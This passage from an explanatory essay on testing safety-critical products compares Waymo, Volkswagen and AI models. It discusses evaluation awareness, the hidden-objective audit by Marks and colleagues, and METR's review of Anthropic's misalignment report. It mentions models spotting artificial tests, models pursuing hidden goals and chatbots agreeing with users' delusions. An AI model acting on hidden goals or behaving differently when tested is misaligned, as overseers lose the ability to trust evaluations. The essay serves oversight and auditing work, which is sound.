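Secrecy does less to prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can detect that even an unfamiliar scenario is artificial. Testers can make scenarios more realistic by basing them on records of actual work, with private information removed. They can also compare the same model's behavior in tests and in ordinary tasks that look alike. Neither method guarantees that the model will mistake a test for real use, and each new model may detect details that the last one missed.

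#### Independent testers

Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's emissions, and school officials, not Waymo, published the count of violations in Austin. Independent testers have less reason than the companies to choose easy conditions or stop looking after a good result, but they need enough access to find the fault.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. Four teams is a small sample, but the result suggests that a law requiring an outside audit should specify what the auditor may see.

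Even a well-informed outsider may doubt that today's methods are good enough. On October 20, 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

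A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious fault, and a model without the fault always passes. The chance that a model has the fault after passing is:

0.1 × chance of missing the fault ÷ (0.1 × chance of missing the fault + 0.9)

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a product has the fault. If the test detects the fault 90 percent of the time, a pass reduces that chance to about 1 percent. If it detects the fault only 20 percent of the time, a pass reduces the chance to about 8 percent. Testers can estimate a test's detection rate by trying it on models with planted faults, as Marks and colleagues did, though a fault that arises naturally may be harder to find.

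METR's reasoning also limits how long its conclusion holds. If the risk is low because a model isn't capable enough to do much damage, a more capable successor needs better evidence even if it gets the same test results.

#### Monitoring in use

Waymo found the first incident after the August update through its own monitoring, but the Austin district's cameras were valuable because the company did not control them. In AI there is often no such independent record, because the developer holds the transcripts. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

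Monitoring is more useful if a regulator asks how many times a product encountered the known condition, as well as how many times it failed. If Waymo's cars encountered 10,000 stopped school buses without passing one illegally, their rate of illegal passes would probably be below 3 in 10,000. A report of "no citations since March" isn't enough to calculate a rate because it doesn't include the number of buses encountered. For a chatbot, the regulator could ask for the number of conversations with signs of a delusion and the share in which the chatbot agreed with it.

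Monitoring can't replace a test before release for a failure that might kill someone the first time it happens.

#### Retesting after updates

For a serious known failure, the maker should repeat at least a short version of the targeted test after every software release, even when the changes seem irrelevant. The engineers who changed Waymo's traffic predictions evidently did not expect the change to affect school buses. Most of these repeat tests can be run in simulation, with track tests or human reviewers for major releases and unexpected results.

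The short version of the test needs enough runs to reveal a change. If a fault rises from 1 percent of runs to 5 percent, a tester who treats a single failure as a warning still has a 36 percent chance of missing the change in 20 runs. With 100 runs, that chance falls to less than 1 percent. However, a model with a stable 1 percent rate would also fail at least once in 100 runs almost two-thirds of the time, so the tester should repeat the test before blaming the update.

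Retesting should not hold up an urgent repair. When cars are already driving past school buses, a regulator can let the maker install a fix after a short test and complete the full test within days. In the meantime, the maker can limit the danger in other ways, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving. The Austin district had asked Waymo for a similar limit, that it stop operating while children were traveling to and from school, but Waymo refused.
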